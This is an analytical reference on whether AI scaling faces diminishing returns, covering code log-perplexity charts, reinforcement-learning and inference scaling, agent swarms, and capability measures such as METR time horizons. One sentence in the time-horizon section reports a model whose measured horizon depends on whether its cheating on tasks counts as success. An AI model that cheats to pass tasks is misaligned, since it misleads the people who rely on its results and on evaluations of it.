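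$$\text{log-perplexity} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i$$

Suppose a line of code has three tokens, and a model gives them probabilities of 90, 50 and 10 per cent. The loss on each token is the negative natural log of its probability, and the average loss is 1.03. If a better model raises the last probability to 20 per cent and the others stay the same, the average falls to 0.80. Easy tokens such as closing brackets add almost nothing, so most of the loss comes from places where the programmer could have written several things.

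These are the figures OpenAI and Microsoft have stated. The last column gives the number of equally likely tokens each loss corresponds to.

| Base model | Log-perplexity | Equally likely tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 2.3 |
| Model that began to resolve open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 2.1 |
| Range where Pachocki expects further new abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 |

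These small differences add up over a program. A drop from 0.91 to 0.76 is 0.15 per token, or 15 over 100 tokens. On a typical stretch of that length, the better model therefore assigns about *e*^15, or 3.3 million, times as much probability to the code the programmer wrote.

### Flat, then steep

The chart Pachocki published covers models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2, plus an unreleased internal model. Mowshowitz sees little difference between the base models of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are almost three years apart. Improvement resumed with GPT-5.3 in early 2026. He calls the change from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 a huge leap, and the internal model is further ahead.

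GPT-4.5 seems to be an exception to the plateau. Mowshowitz puts it level with GPT-5.5, a model from 2026, and says it was the only real advance in pretraining before late 2025. If he is reading the chart correctly, the expensive training run that disappointed many people did lower the loss. OpenAI then went back to base models that predicted code less well but cost less to run, and improved them in post-training. Part of the plateau therefore came from OpenAI's choice of which models to sell.

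Problems specific to OpenAI may also explain part of the apparent slowdown. The Information reported in late 2025 that the company was working on a new base model, partly to fix bugs in its pretraining. Google released Gemini 3 at about the same time. Oriol Vinyals, one of Google's research leaders, credited better pretraining for much of the model's improvement and said he saw no barrier to further gains.

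Cotra, Denain and their colleague Tom Cunningham, who work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the chart. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. The second rate is seven times the first only if everything before 2026 is treated as a single trend. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI released at most 15 months apart, so it was falling by at least 0.064 a year then. The 2026 pace was at most two and a half times as fast as that. The figures fit a long pause between two periods of rapid progress at least as well as they fit a slow trend that suddenly accelerated.

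The insiders of 2024 were therefore roughly right about the models OpenAI was selling. But anyone who concluded from their reports that pretraining was finished was wrong, unless the steep fall in 2026 is a measurement error.

### Scale or better methods?

In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) takes the chart as support for his view that pretraining never plateaued, but would still like to see it plotted against training compute instead of dates. The steep fall could come from a huge increase in compute with poor returns, a modest increase with good returns, or better methods at the same scale. Pachocki attributes most of the acceleration to long-term research and investment in compute and a smaller part to automation, though AI systems have made meaningful contributions to the design of the newest models. He doesn't say how much each contributed.

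Knowing the compute would not be enough, because nobody knows the floor. Suppose that OpenAI's methods had stayed the same since GPT-4 and that its loss followed the compute exponent of the refitted Chinchilla law. The extra compute needed to get from 0.91 to 0.76 would then depend heavily on how unpredictable the code is:

| Assumed floor | Share of reducible loss removed | Compute needed |
|---|---|---|
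| 0.20 | 21% | about 4 times |
| 0.50 | 37% | about 13 times |
| 0.65 | 58% | about 125 times |

The exponent comes from general text, so the table only shows how wide the range is. If OpenAI actually used 100 times GPT-4's compute, the result would be poor if the floor is 0.20, but slightly better than the law predicts if the floor is 0.65.

The disclosure therefore barely affects the claim about scale alone, but it does count against Marcus's explanation of recent progress. A base model's loss measures the neural network before anyone adds a code interpreter, a verifier or a harness, so those tools can't have lowered it directly. They may well account for much of what Claude Code can do, but something inside pretraining also improved a great deal in 2026.

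### Could the curve be an artefact?

According to Mowshowitz, Ord worries that the graph's shape is a product of how OpenAI took its measurements. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts that it is possible, and notes that OpenAI admits the held-out dataset is small.

Random error from a small dataset is unlikely to be the problem. Suppose it had only 100,000 tokens, with a standard deviation of 2 in the surprise at each. The average would then have a standard error of

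$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{100{,}000}} \approx 0.006$$

Neighbouring tokens are related, so the true error is larger, but a fall of 0.15 would still far exceed it. All the models are also scored on the same test, so an unusually hard file raises every score.

A change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, could have distorted the flat stretch. With GPT-4o, OpenAI switched from a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens to one of about 200,000, and Mowshowitz mentions a worry that it may not have corrected for this. A larger vocabulary usually cuts the same file into fewer, longer tokens, and each is harder to predict. If a file's total surprise is 910 and the old tokenizer cuts it into 1,000 tokens, the log-perplexity is 0.91. If the new one cuts it into 950, the same total gives 0.96, and a model that predicts the file equally well looks worse. This could hide some real progress after GPT-4,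 but it can't explain the steep fall, which came almost two years after the switch.

Taylor and McCoy, in *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*, describe the same difficulty in comparisons between companies, whose tokenizers differ. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, suggests dividing the total surprise by the length of the file in bytes, which doesn't depend on the tokenizer:

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{-\sum_i \log_2 p_i}{\text{number of bytes}}$$

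The chart's use of code is a more serious limitation. Coding agents became a central product for AI companies in 2025 and 2026, so OpenAI had good reason to put more and better code into its training data. That would lower the loss on a code test even if the model got no better at history or medicine. Pachocki left GPT-2 and GPT-3 off the chart because they had trained on so little code that their scores would be a poor measure of their general ability. He accepts that this shows how the choice of dataset can mislead, but he chose code because OpenAI relies on those numbers most. Losses on several kinds of text would show whether the improvement of 2026 was general.

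OpenAI's models might also have an advantage on OpenAI's own programs if they trained on other code by the same engineers. Microsoft's result makes it less likely that this explains the whole fall. With OpenAI's permission, Suleyman's team tested MAI-2 Base on the same dataset with the same tokenizer. It scored 0.819, which is well below GPT-4's level and, according to Suleyman, in the same range as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft has an interest in the result, since it is a major investor in OpenAI and supports Pachocki's proposal, but it did train a separate model.

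Nobody outside these companies has repeated the measurements. Xataka's *OpenAI le ha puesto un número a la inteligencia de sus modelos*, a Spanish report, suggests that OpenAI also wanted attention and to set the terms on which its competitors report progress. But the figures show those competitors how far OpenAI has got, and the chart includes nearly three years in which its base models hardly improved. If OpenAI had only wanted to impress people, it could have left those years out by starting the chart in 2025.

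Evidence from other leading companies is more limited. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR also studied Anthropic's research from the inside and saw no diminishing returns strong enough to stop progress from accelerating. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) But Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, and the study covered AI research in general, so it provides little evidence about pretraining.

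### From lower loss to new abilities

Pachocki wants to show more than that loss is falling. He regards a language model as a compressor, because a program that predicts the next token well can store a text in less space. At a log-perplexity of 0.91, a perfect coding scheme would need about 1.31 bits for each token of OpenAI's code, and at 0.76 it would need about 1.10. He argues that as models got better at this one task, they gained abilities nobody had designed:

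- GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs, and GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples.
- GPT-3.5, at 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation.
- GPT-4, at 0.91, could make good use of written-out reasoning, which led OpenAI to train its later reasoning models.
- Below 0.8, models became far more capable in cybersecurity and mathematics.

OpenAI has been testing its models on open mathematics problems for more than a year. When it switched to the model at about 0.76, it began getting what Pachocki calls groundbreaking results. He thinks research on pretraining could see a similar jump as early as 2027, because people in deep learning have a history of missing simple ideas for years.

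The argument is weakest where it infers cause from correlation. Mowshowitz doesn't doubt the account of the mathematics, but he asks how much of the correlation between loss and ability exists only because everything about these models improves over time. The newer models also had better post-training and more reasoning time.

The flat stretch in OpenAI's own chart shows that models can improve a lot without a lower loss. GPT-5.2 was far better at programming and mathematics than GPT-4, although their base models predicted code about equally well. Pachocki can reply that the ability was already latent in GPT-4's base model and that later training drew it out. That may be true, but it makes his view hard to test, because he could call any ability that appears without a lower loss latent. A better test would be to give several base models with different losses the same post-training and then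 compare what they can do.

A model with lower loss can also be less accurate. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically why this can happen: a more confident model gets a better perplexity only if it is right often enough to offset the larger penalty for its confident mistakes. Suppose one model's first choice is correct for 90 per cent of tokens. It gives the correct token a probability of 99 per cent in those cases and 0.1 per cent in the rest, so its log-perplexity is about 0.70. Another model's first choice is correct for only 80 per cent of tokens, but it gives the correct token a probability of 80 per cent when it is right and 15 per cent when it is wrong. Its log-perplexity is about 0.56, which is lower and therefore better, although it makes twice as many mistakes. Such extreme cases are probably rare among models that one company trains in similar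 ways, but they are a reason not to treat a small difference in loss as a difference in reliability.

Pachocki proposes that developers agree not to go below a certain loss until they can better understand and monitor their models. He named no first limit and no date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. At the pace METR measured, OpenAI would go from a loss of 0.76 to Pachocki's next range, 0.68 to 0.70, in about five or six months. He says he doesn't know which abilities will appear at that loss. If loss reaches that range on schedule, that will be good evidence that pretraining still yields gains, but almost any new ability would seem to confirm the rest of his argument.

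## Do reinforcement learning and longer thinking also have diminishing returns?

Since 2024, AI companies have also improved their models by using compute after pretraining. They use some of it for reinforcement learning on graded tasks. They use the rest for inference, which means running the finished model to answer questions, because a model usually does better if it writes a longer chain of reasoning, makes several attempts or works alongside copies of itself.

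A company pays for reinforcement learning once, but it pays for inference with every question. So it matters whether the gains come from reinforcement learning or longer thinking, as well as how quickly they shrink.

### Ord's reading of OpenAI's graphs

When OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, it published two graphs of the model's scores on AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students. One plotted the scores against reinforcement-learning compute and the other against inference compute. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes, but Ord worked out in October 2025 that each covered about a hundredfold increase. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives his readings:

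| What grew 100-fold | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Inference compute | about 20% | about 80% |
| Reinforcement-learning compute | about 33% | about 66% |

The line for reinforcement learning is roughly half as steep, so Ord estimated that going from 20 to 80 per cent would take two hundredfold increases, or 10,000 times the compute. Taken literally, the readings give a smaller number:

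$$10^{\,2 \times 60/33} \approx 4{,}300$$

The estimate is therefore accurate only to within a factor of a few, but a later graph from OpenAI supports it. It shows that over the training of o1 and its successor o3, the score on another version of AIME rose from about 26 to 88 per cent as reinforcement-learning compute grew about 10,000-fold.

Ord then compared reinforcement learning with pretraining. Each generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the one before. Based on earlier research, he assumed that matching such a jump with inference takes about 1,000 times as much inference compute. If reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten as inference, matching the jump would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning compute. This estimate depends heavily on that ratio. With one and a half times as many factors of ten, the increase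 would be about 32,000-fold.

Ord accepted that reinforcement learning was good value at first, because companies had started with so little of it. If it costs 1 per cent as much as pretraining, using ten times as much raises the total training cost by only 9 per cent. Once it costs as much as pretraining, using ten times as much multiplies the total by 5.5. He thought xAI had reached that point with Grok 4 in July 2025 and that its competitors were not far behind. He also argued that reinforcement learning helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer reasoning, so most of its benefit comes with a higher cost per answer.

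Epoch AI agrees with much of this but is wary of the 10,000-fold figure, which rests on a few points from unlabelled graphs. It adds that OpenAI had little reason to train efficiently while reinforcement learning was such a small part of its costs. A better training method could make the line steeper.

### The S-curve

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, measured how much the method matters. They had a model with 8 billion parameters practise mathematics problems, and regularly tested it on 1,000 problems they had held back, with 16 attempts at each. The share of correct attempts followed an S-shaped curve:

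$$R_C - R_0 = (A - R_0) \times \frac{1}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here *R_C* is the share of correct attempts after compute *C*, and *R_0* is the share at the start. *A* is the ceiling the curve approaches. *C*_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and *B* sets how steep the curve is.

In one comparison, *B* was about 2 for their best method. With that value, the model makes this much of its total gain:

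| Compute, as a multiple of *C*_mid | Share of the total gain |
|---|---|
| ¼ | 6% |
| ½ | 20% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 80% |
| 4 | 94% |
| 8 | 98% |

On such a curve, each extra unit of compute improves the model more than the last until the model has made a quarter of its total gain, and less after that. A company that looks only at the early part could easily overestimate the later gains.

The experiments took more than 400,000 GPU-hours, where a GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour. The longest run took 100,000. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first half of that run, and it predicted the second half closely.

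Some changes to the training raised the ceiling, while others mostly changed how fast the model approached it:

| Change | Main effect |
|---|---|
| A different rule for updating the model (CISPO or GSPO instead of DAPO) | higher ceiling |
| More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer | ceiling up from 0.52 to 0.61 |
| More problems in each training step | higher ceiling, slower start |
| Room for about 32,000 tokens of output instead of 14,000 | higher ceiling, slower start |
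| A larger model | much higher ceiling |
| Writing new answers without pausing for each update | faster, similar ceiling |
| A different way of scaling the rewards | little effect on the ceiling |

The arithmetic fix is a good reason to be careful about ceilings. Anyone who had seen only the first curve would have concluded that the model could never get much more than half of its attempts right, when part of the problem was rounding error. But once Khatri and colleagues had combined their best choices, undoing any one of them hardly moved the ceiling and mostly slowed training. Other developers can't rely on these results to tell how much each change would help them.

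### When harder tasks restart the curve

A score can't exceed 100 per cent, so an S-curve may level off only because the problems have become too easy. Under GRPO, the training method described earlier, a model learns nothing from a problem once all its attempts succeed. It can learn again from harder problems, and a new S-curve begins.

This removes the ceiling, but returns still diminish. If each harder set of problems takes ten times as much compute to master as the one before, the model masters one more set with every tenfold increase in compute, as in the toy formula at the start of this reference. Returns would be better than that only if practice on one set reduced the compute needed to master the next.

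At Khatri's ceiling of 0.61, the model would still have failed 39 per cent of the time, so the problems had not become too easy. Harder problems would probably not have helped much, because a model also learns nothing from a problem on which all its attempts fail. Raising the ceiling required a better method, more room to reason or more parameters. Where harder tasks would help, somebody has to build them with reliable graders, which is difficult for much office work.

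Companies also can't easily tell where they are on the curve. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics and another on mathematics and programming. To the first 200 training steps of each run, they fitted Khatri's S-curve and a straight line on a logarithmic axis, which has no ceiling. The two fits were often nearly indistinguishable. When the researchers continued to step 350, nearly doubling the compute, the mathematics run stayed closer to the straight line while the mixed run levelled off.

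Ord recognised that his straight lines could also be the middle of S-curves. If so, going from 80 per cent to 99 would take more than 10,000 times the compute.

### What repeated attempts can reach

Instead of training a model further, a company can let it try again. If each attempt at a question succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *N* attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - p)^N$$

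If each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success, 45 attempts give a 90 per cent chance of at least one success, and 90 attempts give 99 per cent. These are good returns for a single question, because each further tenfold cut in the chance of failure takes another 45 attempts rather than ten times as many.

Returns on a whole set of questions are worse, because some questions are harder than others. With *N* attempts, a model solves most of the questions whose *p* is well above 1/*N* and few of those whose *p* is well below it. If the values of *p* are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 1 in 10,000 and 1, each tenfold increase in attempts lets the model solve about another quarter of the questions. Plotted against the number of attempts on a logarithmic axis, the share of questions solved is a roughly straight line, as in OpenAI's graph for inference.

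On a puzzle task called BoxNet, Cheng's untrained Qwen model succeeded in 3.8 per cent of single attempts. With 1,024 attempts at each puzzle, it solved only 34 per cent of them, though it would have solved practically all of them if they had been equally hard for it. The model could solve some puzzles fairly often and had almost no chance at the rest.

Repeated attempts also need a way to identify a right answer, such as a program's tests or a formal proof checker. Business plans have no such check, so generating a thousand of them mostly gives someone more plans to read.

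### Can training make the rare successes routine?

One reply to worries about inference costs is that training a model on its own best answers reduces the number of attempts it needs. Reinforcement learning does roughly this. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes a prominent view that the base model can already find the right answers occasionally, and reinforcement learning makes it find them reliably. One reason for this view is that base models often catch up with their trained versions when both get many attempts.

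Cheng and colleagues found evidence for the reply, but also a drawback. After training on mathematics alone, the Qwen model solved 9.9 per cent of the BoxNet puzzles in one attempt, up from 3.8, and 51 per cent within 1,024 attempts, up from 34. But in the most common pattern across their tests, especially in mathematics, the trained model did better than the base model on the first attempt and worse over 1,024. It had become more reliable at what it did often but had lost some of its rare successes.

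They also compared how the two versions solved 240 questions. The trained model used an average of 2.66 different strategies per question, compared with 3.24 for the base model. Yet 12.7 per cent of the trained model's answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. Sixteen answers are too few to show that a strategy is new, because the base model might have used it if given more tries.

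So companies can spend once on training to avoid some repeated spending on inference. Researchers still disagree about whether reinforcement learning also lets models find solutions that the base model could not have found.

### Thousands of agents at once

Companies can also run many copies of a model as agents that share the work. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that around 10,000 agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. In an analysis responding to the announcement in October, the futurist Ramez Naam argued that additional agents help get through many problems faster but help much less with solving harder ones.

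Naam sets out how differently returns can diminish. If output is proportional to the number of agents raised to an exponent *a*, doubling it takes 2^(1/*a*) times as many agents. The last column shows what the same rule implies for a swarm of 10,000:

| Exponent | Agents needed to double output | Output of 10,000 agents, compared with one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times as many | 10,000 times |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 100 times |
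| 0.2 | 32 times | about 6 times |
| 0.1 | 1,024 times | about 2.5 times |

He thinks the best evidence on larger teams fits even worse returns, with each doubling of the number of agents adding the same small gain or a shrinking one. Forecasts in which AI systems rapidly improve AI assume far better returns. In one model he cites, twice as many researchers write twice as many papers. In another, doubling the research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast, an exponent of about 1.4.

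One of Naam's figures comes from daily work at OpenAI, where researchers used 124 times as many tokens each but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. That implies an exponent of about 0.1. However, a shortage of chips for running experiments could explain part of the gap, and some of the tokens may have made the experiments better rather than more numerous.

Controlled experiments by other researchers mostly support his caution. The Decoder's *More AI agents isn't always better, new Google and MIT study finds* describes 180 tests that varied only the models and how the agents worked together. Teams did up to 81 per cent better than a single agent on financial analysis, where one agent could study sales while another studied costs. They did 39 to 70 per cent worse at planning in the game Minecraft, where each step changes the conditions for the next. Once a single agent succeeded about 45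 per cent of the time, adding more agents helped little or made the results worse. Stanford researchers likewise found that a single agent did at least as well as a team in almost every comparison, according to The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute*. The exceptions included badly corrupted texts, which teams handled better.

Both groups gave the team and the single agent the same total compute, so they tested whether to divide a fixed budget among several agents. But Naam asks what a company gains by increasing the budget to run more agents.

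An experiment by NTT Research and Harvard comes closer to his question. Each agent saw a small piece of a flag, and the group had to work out which country the flag belonged to. Under30CEO's *More AI Agents Won’t Necessarily Make Enterprise AI Smarter, Study Finds* reports that accuracy rose as agents joined but began to fall beyond about 16 agents, as competing interpretations made it harder for the group to agree.

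Better organisation can raise such a limit. The company behind the coding tool Cursor had a swarm of agents that got stuck because they kept making conflicting changes to the same program. It built a new swarm in which some agents only plan and others only write code, with shared documents for decisions and a neutral agent to settle conflicts. According to The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*, the company asked both swarms to rebuild the database program SQLite from its 835-page manual. The new swarm passed every test in each configuration, and its agents could save about 1,000 changes a second, compared with about 1,000 an hour for the old one. This is good evidence that coordination was the bottleneck. It is less informative about hard problems, because the manual already described what the program had to do.

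Models may also get better at working together. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* reports that OpenAI now trains some models alongside other agents and gives them tools for sending messages. The Stanford tests used models from before this change, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, so they may understate what newer swarms can do. The Navier–Stokes result doesn't show how much adding agents helps, because OpenAI would have to run the same problem with 100 agents and with 1,000 to show what the other 9,000 added.

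Even if Naam is right about hard problems, the consequences depend on what kind of work AI research is. Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, thinks AI research resembles the mathematics that AI systems excel at, where persistence uncovers many easy improvements. If so, thousands of agents could speed up research a lot without any of them solving a harder problem than before. Naam expects that lasting acceleration would need new concepts, and he doubts that larger swarms of agents will produce them.

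### Does the running cost persist?

Ord worries about the cost of inference because a company can't spread it over more users. Epoch AI replies that the cost of achieving any particular result falls quickly. In April 2025, the model o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens of output to score roughly 27 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed only about 5 million for the same score. Each token cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold, equivalent to a little over fivefold a year.

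Epoch AI estimates, very roughly, that the price of achieving a given score generally falls by a factor of five to ten each year. At the faster rate, a job that cost $50,000 would cost $500 two years later. Better chips and software contribute, as does distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate the reasoning of a large one. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) also found very fast price falls in *The Price of Progress*, using a large collection of benchmark results covering knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering.

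Good evidence therefore supports this reply. However, as Epoch AI acknowledges, distilled models tend to do better on benchmarks than in other work, so the price of equally dependable work may be falling more slowly.

The evidence doesn't show that the newest abilities are getting cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues point out that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks required more expensive models. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* predicts that a chip shortage would raise the price of the best models, while smaller models would quickly catch up with today's best. A customer who always wants the best system may keep paying more, even though last year's results get cheaper.

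A model can also cost more to run because it is doing a larger job. In *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, Redwood Research distinguishes this from spending more on the same job, and thinks most recent progress probably didn't come from increases in inference that companies can't sustain. An agent that writes a whole program will use more tokens than one that corrects a line, just as a programmer would need more hours. If the agent's cost grows in proportion to the programmer's, the agent remains just as competitive.

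### A better base model

Improvements in pretraining can make later compute more effective. When Khatri and colleagues applied their method to a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, it outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute and had a much higher performance ceiling. The comparison leaves out the compute used to pretrain the larger model, and each of its training steps and answers may take a different amount of compute than the smaller model's.

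Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied the connection between pretraining and reinforcement learning more systematically. They used models that play chess because they could control everything the models learned from. For a given amount of reinforcement-learning compute, a model's pretraining loss was a good predictor of its performance after reinforcement learning. Performance also rose more steeply during reinforcement learning when models had more pretraining data, with the slope growing roughly in proportion to the amount of data.

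If language models behave the same way, the slopes Ord read from o1 and o3 depend on their base models as well as on reinforcement learning. The same reinforcement learning would then have produced larger gains after OpenAI's pretraining loss fell in 2026. Nobody has published a comparable experiment on the largest language models, and chess suits reinforcement learning unusually well because its rules are fixed and its results are clear.

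## If returns diminish, why have measured abilities kept rising?

Pretraining, reinforcement learning and longer thinking all have diminishing returns. Yet scores on ability tests have kept rising since 2023, and have risen faster since 2024.

### One number from many tests

Models soon get nearly full marks on any single test, so Epoch AI combines dozens of tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method assumes that a model's score on a test depends on the gap between the model's ability *C* and the test's difficulty *D*:

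$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(C - D)}}$$

Here *α* sets how sharply the test separates weaker models from stronger ones. A program finds the values that best fit all the scores at once. Because the tests overlap in difficulty, Epoch AI can compare a new model scored only on hard tests with an old one scored only on easy ones. The zero point and unit size are arbitrary, so Epoch AI set them by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

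These are some of the models that held the record:

| Model | Release | Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 |

The record has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, while models without reasoning have gained about 6 points a year. GPT-4.5, an expensive product of pretraining, disappointed many users. It scored 137.6, almost 9 points above GPT-4o but 5 points below o1, which was already two months old.

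### How long a task can a model finish?

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced a measure of ability called the 50 per cent time horizon, which is the time skilled humans take on tasks that a model completes with a 50 per cent success rate. It put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at around 50 minutes and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

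METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to attempt its tasks, which mostly involve software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each AI agent six times on every task and fits a curve to the results:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the 50 per cent horizon and *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR also reads off the length at which the curve reaches 80 per cent. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives these values from METR's data file as it stood in October 2026:

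| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours |

On METR's current fit, the 50 per cent horizon has doubled about every 129 days since 2023.

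The longest horizons are very uncertain. Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more, so METR warns against relying on any value above that. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) cites a margin of error of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, and Lee couldn't tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real. The estimates also depend on how METR counts cheating. GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

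Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, in November 2026. It added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. Some abilities were still improving exponentially. But when models had to design new tests for AI systems, METR's staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

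Naam thinks the gap between tests and ordinary work is large and growing. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that models handle much shorter tasks there than METR's chart suggests. He says the length of task that models at OpenAI complete 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from METR's chart predict. Employees may give better models harder work, which could explain some of the slow growth, but it doesn't explain why the models handled shorter tasks to begin with.

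### From half the time to nearly always

The 80 per cent horizon is a better guide than the 50 per cent horizon to what an agent can do without close review, because few employers would accept a worker who fails half the time. Across the models in the table, the 80 per cent horizon is about four to ten times shorter.

METR doesn't publish a 99 per cent horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, mostly very short ones, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. METR expects the 99 per cent horizon to grow at a similar rate to the other horizons. If the fitted curve still held at 99 per cent, the early Mythos Preview's horizon there would be between three and four minutes, compared with 17 hours at 50 per cent.

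If the horizons at every success rate double every 129 days and the ratios between them stay the same, a model that completes tasks of a certain length half the time would have a successor that completes them 80 per cent of the time about 11 months later. Reaching 99 per cent would take about three years in total. The three-year figure is only a rough illustration, because it uses the part of the curve in which METR has least confidence. Still, models can improve exponentially and take years to become dependable at work they can already sometimes do, much as in Karpathy's march of nines.

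### Growing inputs

The simplest reason that scores keep rising is that companies keep spending more, and exponential growth in compute can offset diminishing returns.

Epoch AI's data contain a rough test of what size contributes by itself. Alibaba released its programming model Qwen2.5-Coder in six sizes, trained in much the same way on much the same data:

| Parameters | Index | Gain per doubling of parameters |
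|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 87.3 | |
| 1.5 billion | 102.4 | 9.5 |
| 3 billion | 107.2 | 4.9 |
| 7 billion | 112.7 | 4.5 |
| 14 billion | 116.1 | 3.3 |
| 32 billion | 119.2 | 2.6 |

Each doubling takes twice as many extra parameters as the one before but adds fewer points. These are diminishing returns on a measure of ability rather than loss, although the margins of error are wide, especially for the smallest models, and increasing the data as well would have helped.

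Training compute grew almost 70-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4, or nearly fivefold a year. At 2.6 points per doubling, that would add about 6 points a year. This matches Epoch AI's figure for models without reasoning, but partly by luck, because those models also benefited from better methods. To gain 14 points a year at the same rate, a company would need to multiply its number of parameters by about 40 every year.

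Reinforcement learning gave companies another input they could increase quickly from a low base. *METR Time Horizons* (2026), a forum post, estimates that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year by January 2026, up from threefold before 2024. It predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of compute.

### Small gains per step

Suppose a task has *n* steps, a model gets each right with probability *p*, and one mistake ruins the task. The chance of success is *p*^*n*. Setting this equal to one half gives the number of steps the model can complete half the time:

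$$n = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p} \approx \frac{0.69}{1-p}$$

The approximation works when *p* is close to 1. It means that halving the error rate doubles the length of task.

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 | less than 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha, Arun and colleagues argue that short tests therefore make progress look slower than it is. Raising accuracy on each step from 99 to 99.9 per cent barely changes the score on a test of single steps, but it lets the model complete tasks ten times as long. Task length can grow exponentially even while each year's gain in accuracy shrinks.

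However, compounding doesn't reduce the compute needed to lower a model's error rate per step. Suppose that rate fell with compute in the same way as reducible loss does under the refitted Chinchilla law. Halving it, and so doubling the length of task the model can complete, would take about 49 times as much compute. For horizons to double every 129 days through added compute alone, compute would have to grow 49-fold over the same period. The true relationship between loss and errors per step may be much more favourable, but growth in horizons still depends on growing inputs or better methods.

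### Adding numbers until something goes wrong

Sinha and colleagues tested how well models carry out many easy steps in a row. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, so any failure came from carrying out the steps.

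They ran four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and three sizes of Google's Gemma 3, and had the models answer without writing out their reasoning. All but the two smallest models got the first step right almost every time. But even the largest Qwen3, which did best, completed 15 turns without a mistake in less than half of its runs. If its accuracy had stayed at 99 per cent on every turn, its chance of a run without mistakes would have taken about 69 turns to fall to half.

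Larger models stayed accurate for many more steps than smaller ones, although most of the models were equally good at a single step. The gains didn't seem to shrink with size, but the researchers chose not to fit a scaling law because they had at most four sizes per model family.

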